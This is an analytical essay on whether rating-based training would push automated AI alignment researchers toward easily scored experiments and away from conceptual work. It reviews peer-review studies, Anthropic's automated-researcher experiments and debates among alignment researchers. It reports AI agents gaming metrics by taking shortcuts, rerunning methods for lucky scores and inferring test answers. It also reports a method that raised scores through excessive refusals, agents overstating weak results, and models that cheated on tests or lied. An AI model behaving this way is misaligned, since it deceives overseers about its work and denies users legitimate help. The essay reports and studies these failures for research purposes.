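Machine-learning conferences are closer to alignment research. Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues (*Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review*, 2025) examined 3,798 submissions to ICLR in 2023. Yu and colleagues used ratings from the same conference to train their reward model for research ideas. Two reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at 0.36. The correlation was 0.24 when both reviewers reported a confidence of 2 out of 5 and 0.49 when both reported 5, but only 10% of reviewers reported 5.

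Reviewers' stated confidence carries some information about how reliable their scores are. An analysis of 34,402 reviews in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) supports this, finding that reviewers' confidence scores were consistent with how much they hedged in their text. If reviewers were less confident about essays than about experiments, we could expect their essay scores to be noisier.

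Less confident reviewers seem to give papers higher ratings. Zahorodnii and colleagues found that papers with higher ratings received less confident reviews on average, and *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that more confident reviewers gave lower ratings and wrote more about weaknesses. Reviewers who don't fully understand a paper may give it the benefit of the doubt, or confident reviewers may simply find more faults. In either case, if raters of alignment research behaved the same way, their doubt about an essay could raise its score.

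According to *Paper Copilot* (2025), an analysis of reviews at AI conferences, reviewers' stated confidence plays only a secondary role in ICLR decisions. Disagreement among reviewers seems to matter more. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), which covers ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, found that among papers with average scores above 6, the rejected ones had more widely spread scores than the accepted ones. Among papers that averaged below 5, the accepted ones had the wider spread.

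The benchmark study and the essay in the opening case both average 6.7, but the essay, with scores of 3, 7 and 10, would probably have had a worse chance of acceptance at ICLR. This is the clearest sign in these records that people treat disagreement as shrinkage would, penalising it in good work and forgiving it in bad work. It could also arise because a single low score sometimes reflects a real flaw that the other reviewers missed.

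Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, found that among 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026, those with the same average score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. At a score of about 5, the average acceptance rate was 52.6% for the five most favoured topics and 6.6% for the five least favoured. These extremes exaggerate the effect, because with about 80 papers per topic, luck alone would produce averages of roughly 40% and 20%, and because the comparison mixes years with different standards. In 2026 alone, the typical gap between two topics at this score was about 6 percentage points. A stricter test still found that topic helps to predict acceptance, but the evidence was modest (p = 0.028).

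Reviewers' confidence did not explain the pattern. Across research areas, average confidence had almost no correlation with the score a paper needed for an even chance of acceptance (−0.10, p = 0.63).

Xu and colleagues do not compare theory with experiments directly, but two of their topics, gradient descent and bandits, contain a lot of mathematical analysis. Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, and bandits are problems of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. In 2025 and 2026, ICLR accepted between 33% and 36% of papers on these topics, compared with 30% of all papers over the six years. Theory of this kind was not at an obvious disadvantage. But it consists largely of theorems, so these acceptance rates are weak evidence about how reviewers treat the conceptual part of agent foundations.

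### How panels judge conceptual fields

The best-known study of peer review for work that people must judge by argument is qualitative. For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members of panels that award American grants and fellowships in the humanities and social sciences, and observed some of their meetings. Philosophy was a problem case because panellists from other fields often found its proposals obscure or uninteresting, while philosophers tended to believe that only other philosophers could judge them properly.

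A lack of experiments does not by itself prevent reviewers from agreeing. Historians largely agreed on what careful work looks like, and economists shared standards based on mathematical methods, though literary scholars disagreed about the standards themselves. Philosophers' ratings of one another might therefore be quite consistent, which fits Carlsmith's concession that analytic philosophers often agree on which work is of top quality.

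Lamont's interviews suggest two problems that a panel's makeup could create for an essay on what it means for an agent to accept correction, though they don't measure how reliable the scores were. The essay's ratings would be noisy if the philosophers on the panel liked it and the experimentalists did not, and might be consistently low if nearly everyone on the panel was an experimentalist. Lamont also found that panellists tried to judge each proposal by the standards of its own field, which would be harder for raters who had to use one scoring guide for both experiments and essays.

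### Novel proposals and meaningless formulas

Raters may also consistently give work low scores because it is new. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) by running a grant competition in medical research at a leading American university. They randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 expert evaluators, producing 2,130 ratings. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to proposals close to their own expertise. The researchers argue that merely noisier scoring of unfamiliar work would not produce this pattern.

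Because evaluators were assigned at random, differences between proposals can't easily explain the result for closeness to their expertise. The result for novelty is less secure, because novelty could not be randomly assigned and the most novel proposals might have been worse. If the bias against novelty is real, raters trained in present methods could mark down an unfamiliar theory of agency, even if they all understood it equally well. They could also mark down an unusual experiment, so the bias would favour empirical work only if conceptual work tended to be more novel. The result for expertise would instead favour essays if experimentalists were harsher on experiments because they knew the methods well.

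Kimmo Eriksson's *The nonsense math effect* (2012) shows how unfamiliarity can raise a score. He gave 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence to one of them with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense in its new context. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation as better research, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not.

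The participants read only abstracts and had no reason to check them carefully, so the result may not carry over to paid expert raters. But agent foundations research often uses formalism that few raters can follow. An AI system trained on the ratings of people who could not check its equations might learn to add equations that make its work look more like theory without improving the theory. Eriksson's results suggest that raters with mathematical training would be less easily impressed.

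These two experiments are compatible. Boudreau and colleagues studied how evaluators respond to new combinations of ideas within their broad field, whereas Eriksson studied how people respond to a familiar sign of rigour that they cannot evaluate. An essay in agent foundations could therefore lose points for its unfamiliar question and gain points for its notation.

### What happens to a field's choice of topics

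The claim about AI researchers concerns what they will choose to study, and two lines of research examine this choice among human scientists. In *The UK Research Assessment Exercise and the narrowing of UK economics* (2013), Lee, Pham and Gu examined the periodic assessments that determined much of British universities' research funding. They argue that the economics panels favoured papers in a small set of mainstream journals, so departments that wanted high ratings hired economists who published there. As a result, they say, economists from other schools, such as Marxists and Post-Keynesians, nearly disappeared from the top-rated departments.

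This looks like a reward changing what its recipients produce, but it is hard to show that the assessments caused the change. There was no comparable group of British departments outside the assessments, and economics also became more uniform in the United States, which had no such system. Departments might have hired the same people anyway because they thought mainstream work was better. Lee was a prominent critic of mainstream economics, which is a reason to want independent confirmation of his data, though not to reject it. Even if the assessments did narrow the field, they narrowed it towards certain journals rather than towards experiments, since mainstream economics includes a great deal of abstract theory.

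The other line of research is about AI tools. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), a study that *Nature* later accepted, analyses 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But as a group, they moved towards areas with the most data, and the range of topics narrowed.

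The comparison is observational, so some of the advantage may come from productive scientists adopting AI sooner. Ratings also may not have caused the narrowing. AI tools work best where there is plenty of data, and researchers may choose topics where the tools are useful. An AI system that did alignment research might drift towards benchmarks for the same reason, even if raters scored essays with perfect reliability.

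*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to disagree, since it associates AI use in research with greater novelty and more citations. Both results can be true, because each paper may combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a whole crowd into fewer areas. Even accurate ratings of AI researchers' individual works could therefore miss a narrowing that is visible only across all of them.

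The studies of agreement do not easily explain the narrowing that other studies found. Suppose two kinds of research vary equally in quality, but raters' errors are 13% larger for the second kind, which is the Norwegian gap between the humanities and the natural sciences. If the reliability is 0.30 for the first kind, it is about 0.25 for the second. Under the earlier rule that keeps works with a shrunken score above 1, about 3.4% of the first kind and 2.3% of the second would pass. This still favors the first kind, but much less than the 10% and 3% in the earlier example, and the difference seems too small to explain how a school of thought could nearly vanish from leading departments.

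If Lee and colleagues are right, unorthodox economics suffered more from British assessors' low opinion of it than from their uncertainty about its value. Among scientists who use AI, the supply of data seems to matter more than ratings. So if AI researchers drifted towards experiments, noisy ratings would not necessarily be the cause. A developer could test this by averaging more ratings for each essay. The drift should weaken if noise is the cause, but continue if the cause is raters' tastes or the supply of data.

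## What automated alignment researchers have worked on so far

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies of AI agents that do alignment research with little human help. The agents tried to raise automatically computed scores, so neither study can show how raters' doubt affects an AI researcher. But the studies do show how people choose problems for such agents, and what the agents do with the choices left to them.

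### A problem with an automatic score

The first study, from April, was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model as the teacher and one about eight times larger as the student. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They measured success by performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between the teacher and the best possible student that training closes.

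Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% after training on the correct answers. If the student reaches 75% with only the teacher's help, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a score of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their best method scored 0.97, and the run cost about $18,000.

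The agents' methods worked less reliably in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods in Anthropic's production training, the 0.5-point improvement was within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, but also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

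The agents also gamed the metric. Some found shortcuts to the right answers that didn't use the teacher, some reran the same method until they got a lucky score, and some worked out test answers from changes in their scores. They could submit unlimited predictions, which may have inflated the 0.97.

Even this automatic score depends partly on human ratings. Some of the correct answers came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, the datasets whose makers discarded the most disputed ratings. An agent that found a better way to learn from real disagreement between people might therefore have received little credit.

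### Ten failures with public benchmarks

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August), covered ten common problems, including deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's false beliefs) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one problem at a time for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score.

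The score was the geometric mean of a method's results on three to five benchmarks. Each result was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten problems. The leading methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the ones that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. One team worked on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text take control of a model, and received scores from only one benchmark. Its method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but of two related benchmarks, it closed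 2% of the gap on one and worsened results on the other.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem. The highest of that many noisy scores tends to be above the method's true performance.

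The size of the agents' lead also depends on which results are compared. On deception, the human methods closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents' runs closed 85%, but the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could choose or build the benchmarks, agents could find promising methods, and people could then refine those methods. They do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

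### How the agents' ideas narrowed

The April study by Wen and colleagues contains the finding closest to the claim about AI researchers. They ran one team of nine agents that each started from a different assigned research direction, and another team whose agents chose their own. The assigned directions were deliberately vague. For example, one agent was told to use tools that examine a model's internal workings, and another to give some training examples more weight.

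Claude then sorted every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and combining several models. The researchers measured diversity with Shannon entropy, which ranges from 0 bits if every idea belongs to one family to about 3.5 bits if the ideas are spread evenly over all eleven. The agents without assigned directions quickly concentrated on a few families, especially self-training. Assigned directions prevented this, and the team that had them improved faster and reached a higher final score. The team without them still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline.

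This result gives some support to the premise about choice, because agents that were free to choose their methods drifted towards the same ones. It does not show a bias against conceptual work, because the agents had no real option of doing any. All the families of methods were ways of training or using a model, and an agent could score only by submitting predictions, so an essay on what it means to supervise a more capable system would have earned nothing.

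The score may not have caused the narrowing. The researchers did not train the agents on their scores, so the agents could learn only by reading results as they worked. In earlier trials, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of ideas before testing any, and this pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training. The model therefore seems to have favoured some methods from the start. If a developer trained such a model on ratings and found that it preferred experiments, they would need to compare that preference with the model's preference before training.

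In the August study, the agents mostly converged on methods that were already popular in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But on two problems, the agents switched to a different type of training partway through, once it began to score better. So scores can change which methods the agents choose, even when the agents aren't trained on those scores.

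Chen and colleagues also found that giving agents different starting points kept their methods diverse only briefly. They ran teams on jailbreaks with no human idea, one human idea for the whole team, or a different human idea for each of the five agents, and repeated each arrangement seven times. Teams with five ideas started out more diverse than teams with one (1.9 bits compared with 1.5), but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, which is about the diversity that results when ten out of every eleven methods come from one family. Teams with human ideas scored no better than those without.

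The two studies may disagree because their instructions differed. The April agents received a vague direction, while the August agents received a specific method and permission to abandon it if something else worked better. The studies also used different problems and models. It is therefore unclear how long an assigned direction would keep an AI researcher working on a question that earned low scores.

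In another test in the August study, agents could train a method only if an AI judge rated it surprising enough, given the existing literature. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power-seeking. A judge who preferred checkable work might similarly shift the agents' proposals towards it. But this test used an AI judge as a filter, and benchmarks could still score every proposed method.

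The agents could also drift within a fixed assignment. In a week-long run on a larger model, they had to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0, partly by making the model refuse harmless requests. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 methods that failed a check, 69 made the model refuse too much. Without the check for excessive refusals, the researchers would have selected a higher-scoring method that made the model less useful.

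### Who chose the measurable problems

In both studies, people restricted the agents to measurable problems before the agents had produced anything to rate. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and adds that "Most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat as this one." Chen and colleagues chose well-known failures partly because these already had public benchmarks. They contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report.

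Chen and colleagues also selected benchmarks for their reliability. The untrained model had to score between 0.05 and 0.9, so that it had some ability to build on and room to improve. Each benchmark also needed at least 25 test cases, so that a real improvement would stand out from noise. These rules are sensible for an experiment, but they exclude any research question that nobody has built a good enough measure for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing failures too new or too rare to have benchmarks, where the agents would have nothing to optimise.

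This is evidence that tasks with automatic checks get more attention, but it is not evidence for the related claim that noisy ratings lower the reward for essays.

Other evaluations of automated researchers have a similar focus. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classifies evaluations by the strongest claim they can support. Most of the evaluations selected for the paper test whether a system completes a specified task correctly, and the paper describes assessing real scientific contributions as a goal for future work.

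The developers hope automation will also help with other kinds of research. Wen and colleagues argue that agents could take over well-specified problems, leaving people more time for the "vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". Anthropic also hopes better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents to evaluate fuzzier tasks, such as deciding what a research project should include.

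If this happened, people might do more conceptual research while the agents did almost none. The field's balance would then depend on how much work each group produced, and neither study measured whether researchers changed what they worked on. But cost could make measurable projects increasingly attractive to funders. The April study cost about $22 per agent-hour, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, the $18,000 that bought 800 hours of agents' work would buy 120 hours of a researcher's time.

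### Open-ended questions in empirical research

Empirical research also includes work that no metric can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions.

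The authors rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering without help and proposed directions similar to the authors' own. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They also gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

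Better feedback might not have been enough. The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviews identified many of the problems the human authors later raised. No review recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results instead of changing the research.

These are only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI agent had written the papers. They may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same weaknesses, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the result.

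Experiments by AI systems will therefore not always earn high ratings. The two reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5, which suggests that experts can sometimes recognise poor empirical work easily. If a developer trained agents like these on expert ratings, and shrank the scores towards an average set by human papers, the agents might gain by writing essays instead, because shrinkage penalises below-average work less where ratings are noisier. Kirgis and colleagues did not ask for essays, so their study does not show whether the agents' conceptual work would have been better or worse.

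### Systems trained on ratings, rubrics and citations

Several groups have trained AI systems on judgements of research quality. The closest case to the one the claim describes is *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas on a five-point scale. Gu, Lin and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings and used it to train a small language model to propose ideas. Each researcher then compared ideas from the system trained on their ratings with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One researcher preferred their own system's ideas in 19 of 30 comparisons and the other in 17 of 30, which could easily be chance.

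A reward model trained on one researcher's ratings correctly predicted which of two ideas the other researcher would prefer about 75% of the time. Reward models trained on ratings by three language models predicted the researchers' preferences only 46% to 67% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the reward models trained on language models' ratings also received a literature review, while the others saw only the request and the idea. Still, a developer who replaced experts with AI raters to save time might train a system towards a different taste in research.

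TIGER also includes a direct penalty for ideas that are hard to check. A separate AI judge gives each idea a feasibility score from 0 to 4, and the reward falls by

feasibility penalty = (4 − feasibility score) ÷ 4

The penalty applies to studies that are "difficult to execute or evaluate". If an experiment and an essay appeal equally to the researcher, but the judge gives the experiment 4 for feasibility and the essay 1, the essay's reward is 0.75 points lower. This is the clearest example of an existing system whose rewards favor easily scored research, although the bias comes from a deliberate rule rather than noise in the ratings.

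Gu and colleagues trained one version of their system without the AI judge's penalties for low feasibility, novelty, significance and coherence, and for unsupported claims. A language model comparing the two versions preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 cases. The test removed all five penalties together, so it does not show what the feasibility penalty contributed.

In one published example, a model was asked for ideas about environments for training AI agents. Before training, the model proposed more complex environments in which several agents interact. After training, it proposed comparing two kinds of rules for such environments and measuring how well agents cope with disturbances. The second idea is easier to test, but this is a single example from a system trained on a language model's ratings, and both ideas are empirical.

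Other systems also reward testable ideas. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes HARPA, whose reward model scores hypotheses on how testable and well grounded they are. *LDC* (2024) trains an idea generator on scores for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. The effectiveness score is based mainly on experimental results, so a conceptual paper without experiments would have no obvious score.

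Using citations as a measure of quality avoids the need to collect new ratings. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. They then used a version of this model to reward other systems for proposing follow-up ideas to existing papers. Three language models, deciding by majority vote, preferred the ideas from the larger of these systems to those it produced before this training 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so its impact is unknown.

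The strongest citation model judged 90% of pairs correctly in mathematics, 84% in computer science and 81% in physics. Its higher score in mathematics suggests that theoretical work isn't always harder to judge. But the gaps in citations may have been larger in some fields than in others, and citations measure a paper's popularity rather than its quality.

Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same field and period, so the model could not learn to prefer a whole field because its papers get more citations. It could still learn to prefer some topics within a field. In one published example, it favoured a paper on optimisation over one on creating training data, partly because it predicted that interest in optimisation algorithms would last longer. A citation reward could therefore shift an AI researcher towards popular topics even if raters were never unsure.

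In most of these systems, the developers decide what the research is about. TIGER compares ideas only within a single research request, and Tong and colleagues' system starts from a given paper. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) trains a model on predicted impact but gives every model the same research goal. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), from Meta, also starts from set goals and scores research plans against criteria extracted from existing papers. Such training can improve how a system approaches a question but gives it little opportunity to choose a different one.

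CycleResearcher, which writes whole manuscripts, comes closer to being trained on peer review. Its reward comes from a second model that imitates human reviewers' scores, according to *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026). If those reviewers favoured some topics and CycleResearcher were free to choose its topic, it could learn to favour the same ones.

None of these projects appears to have measured whether training changed the topics a system chose. No one seems to have trained automated alignment researchers on expert ratings and then tracked which research agendas they pursued. The premises about rewards and about choice have therefore apparently not been tested together.

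A modified version of TIGER could test whether training makes conceptual proposals rarer and whether the feasibility penalty is the cause. Researchers could replace TIGER's specific requests with an open one, such as a request for useful alignment research, and count the conceptual proposals before and after training. They could then train a second copy without the developers' feasibility penalty. If conceptual proposals became rarer only in the copy with the penalty, the penalty would be the cause. If they became equally rare in both, researchers would have to look for the cause in the ratings or in how the reward model learned from them.

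## Whether easily rated work deserves its advantage

The modified version of TIGER could show that training makes conceptual proposals rarer, but it could not show whether the change was a mistake. If experiments do more than essays to make AI safe, a developer should want more experiments. The premise about merit concerns only the part of the shift that goes beyond what merit justifies. Nobody can measure merit directly, so the evidence for and against this premise consists mostly of arguments between experts.

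### What experiments do for a field

Experiments help a field get rid of wrong ideas. Some scientists can tell early, from indirect hints, which theory is right, and they can keep collecting evidence until even the sceptics give in. Philosophers who are right cannot do this, so a bad idea can survive indefinitely, and the people who hold it can rise in the profession and hire others who agree with them.

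Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues add that such correction works less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

If alignment is like physics, rewarding checkable work saves raters trouble and also makes errors easier to find. Suppose an AI system produces a thousand flawed experiments and a thousand flawed essays. Other researchers could find many of the flawed experiments by repeating them, but they might argue about the essays for decades.

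Supporters of empirical work also point to its record. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) argued early on, in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, that progress in deep learning had come from experiments rather than theory. Carlsmith asks how much untestable conceptual research it took to build rockets and nuclear reactors. He agrees that aligning a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, will require deep theoretical understanding. But he thinks experiments can provide much of it, and that theories which make no predictions may be less useful as well as harder to judge.

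The comparison with rockets has an obvious weakness, because engineers could watch rockets explode and try again. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe version of this process, since an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith answers that engineers often extend a well-tested understanding to cases too dangerous to test, as in nuclear safety. So the disagreement is largely about whether we can learn enough from experiments on today's models to predict the behavior of much more capable ones.

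Ease of rating may also be a sign of quality. In the LMCA ratings, experts disagreed mostly because they interpreted unclear texts differently, and an essay that three experts each interpret differently probably has a fault. But raters who find an essay vague can already give it a lower score. A developer who then subtracts more points because the raters disagreed may be penalising the same fault twice.

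Even if empirical work deserves some advantage, there is no reason to expect training to give it the right amount. In the earlier example, the same ratings led to a mix of 55:45 or 86:14, depending on how strongly the developer penalised the system for moving away from its starting model. Developers choose that penalty for other reasons. If the best mix were 70:30, training would produce it only by luck, so a developer who wanted that mix would do better to ask for it.

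### Carlsmith's sequence

Carlsmith's case for starting with empirical research begins with speed. If AI systems do most of the work of making AI more capable while alignment still depends on people, the people will be too few and too slow. He therefore wants AI systems that can safely do every task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building them should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which could do the same research, and they could then help with the rest of the problem. He proposes to get there in three steps:

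1. Automate empirical alignment research, because people can evaluate it with experiments and sometimes with formal methods.
2. Use these automated researchers to find better ways of evaluating AI systems' work.
3. Use the better evaluation methods to automate conceptual research.

The second step includes scalable oversight, which means using AI tools to help people judge work they could not judge well alone. For example, researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and see which oversight methods help people catch them. The second step also includes studying generalisation, or how a system's behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. Researchers could train a system on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones with known answers to learn when its skill carries over. The judge trained on LMCA ratings is a small example of the second step, since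 it was an experiment in evaluating conceptual arguments.

Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first expert-level automated researchers will not require major conceptual advances. Even at that stage, he thinks conceptual work would help developers choose between projects and combine their evidence into an overall case for safety.

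His argument therefore supports doing empirical research first, but not favoring it permanently. Letting conceptual work nearly disappear during the first step would also be a mistake. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work, and Carlsmith lists this shortage of data as a separate reason why automation might fail. A system that had written almost no essays, and had even fewer rated, would be a poor starting point for the third step.

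Leike is also optimistic about automation. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable, but acknowledges that some earlier models behaved worryingly after a lot of reinforcement learning. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. In replies to readers, he added that researchers have had to push models hard to make them misaligned, and that further training then removed the problem. He would train a human-level automated researcher on data from alignment researchers and let it work out how to go far beyond human level.

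His confidence rests partly on his view that, for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it, as he said in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He now describes getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks as one of the biggest weak points in the plan. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes him as saying that a problem being solvable doesn't mean it has been solved, and that people have to keep doing the work.

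An objection to Carlsmith's first step is that good experiments depend on conceptual thinking. Critics of his essay give an example from neuroscience. One published estimate of how long brain cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal is about 1 millisecond, and another is about 10. Repeating the experiments would only reproduce both numbers. One experiment probably measured how quickly the chemical clears from the gap between the cells rather than how quickly the cells reabsorb it. Someone has to think of that possibility before any experiment can test it.

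Carlsmith replies that this kind of thinking still counts as empirical research in his sense, because people can test the explanation once somebody has proposed it. The critics respond that perhaps nobody will propose it. A reviewer can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper has missed something specific, but has no easy way to confirm a claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thinks other sciences face much the same difficulty and that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it. Until they do, raters might give high marks to an AI researcher whose measurements are easy to repeat but do not measure what it claims they measure.

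### The streetlight argument

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) thinks his field already has this bias. *The Field of AI Alignment* begins with a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth argues most alignment researchers work on problems where they can easily show progress and avoid the problems that matter most. He had hoped the field would settle on a shared framework and then advance much faster, but says this hope is "basically dead". He believes people flinch from hard problems and soon find a new excuse for doing so if someone refutes their first one.

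If he is right, ratings from these researchers would pass their habits on to AI systems. This would be a shared bias in what raters value, like favouritism towards one's own school, rather than a legibility bias.

One of several objections to Wentworth's essay is that if the popular research agendas were doomed, he should be able to convince other researchers of this. Flinching might explain why people defend their own work, but it explains less well why colleagues working on something else also remain unconvinced.

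Another objection is that people often can't tell in advance which work will matter. When OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote an article about unicorns in 2019, it was unclear whether this was a first step towards general AI or just a curiosity. Interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, may be in a similar position today. One defender of the streetlight argument accepted this point about interpretability and said the area was much closer to a healthy field. The argument is therefore a criticism of only some empirical research.

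The field's history suggests another reason for the move away from theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which developed agent foundations as a research agenda, in effect declared defeat, and many people concluded that the approach had failed. They may have left agent foundations because its best-known supporters did, rather than because experiments offered easier success.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, shares the concern about easy problems but draws a different conclusion. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that current models are fairly well aligned, but that researchers have met only the easy versions of the main difficulties. So far, people can usually detect misbehaviour by reading what a model writes, but they may not be able to when models do things too complex to follow or hide their aims better. Hubinger is still most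 concerned about training on long tasks, such as running a company, which could reward a system for gaining resources and power. In early 2024, he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20 to 25%.

However, the research he recommends for these hard problems is mostly experimental. It includes interpretability, methods for predicting how models generalise, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to study them. One can therefore believe that easy problems get too much attention without believing that essays deserve more.

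This suggests that the legibility bias may also exist within empirical research. Raters can easily score a study of whether chatbots give in to users, because anyone can see when they do. Raters will find it harder to score an experiment on whether a training method would still be safe when nobody can check the results, because experts may disagree about whether the experiment's artificial setting resembles the real one. Training on ratings could favour the first kind of study over the second even if it didn't change the number of essays.

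### When solving a visible problem does harm

Wei Dai argues that progress on some problems can do harm as well as distract from others. According to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, company leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they can see that a safety problem is unsolved. Solving it therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the problems they don't see.

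Suppose a company will deploy a powerful system as soon as it solves a visible problem, one that its leaders understand, even if a hidden problem that they don't understand still makes the system dangerous. As things stand, the visible problem will take four years to solve and the hidden one five, so the company will run a dangerous system for a year. If some researchers move to the visible problem, it might take three years and the hidden one six, which would extend the dangerous period to three years. If researchers instead move to the hidden problem, so that it takes four years and the visible one five, there is no dangerous period.

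Dai points out that problems which leaders find obscure are more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders too. If raters also find them harder to score, a legibility bias would push AI researchers towards the problems that Dai thinks can be harmful to solve. This connection to ratings is loose, though, because the problems leaders understand are not always the ones experts can score.

The most common objection is that leaders may deploy a system even if they can see its problems. One critic notes that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". In the example above, if the company would deploy its system after three years regardless, solving the visible problem by then would remove one of the two dangers. Dai replies that his argument still applies to any safety problems that would delay deployment.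 This answers the objection, but if there are few such problems, the argument gives little reason to worry about most empirical research.

Other objections concern how visible and less visible problems are related. Dai discusses a reply, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that work on a visible problem, such as aligning today's models, may build knowledge needed for a less visible one. Dai doubts how far this holds and asks whether working on even less visible problems would be better. Another reader points out that visibility is a matter of degree, so working on a partly understood problem may help leaders see it. Others think many of the philosophical problems can wait if people first build an AI system that accepts correction, although someone would then have to decide when to correct it and might decide badly.

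The objection most relevant to the premise about merit is that leaders may understand some problems better because those problems matter more. If so, Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent work to fruitless speculation. The critic who raised this asked for examples of problems that once seemed obscure and were now obviously important. Dai had left examples out of his essay because he expected readers to dismiss them, but he later published a list of problems he had tried to make more widely understood. He says some of them have become clearer to others over time. His list is some evidence that obscure problems can matter, but it cannot show how often they do.

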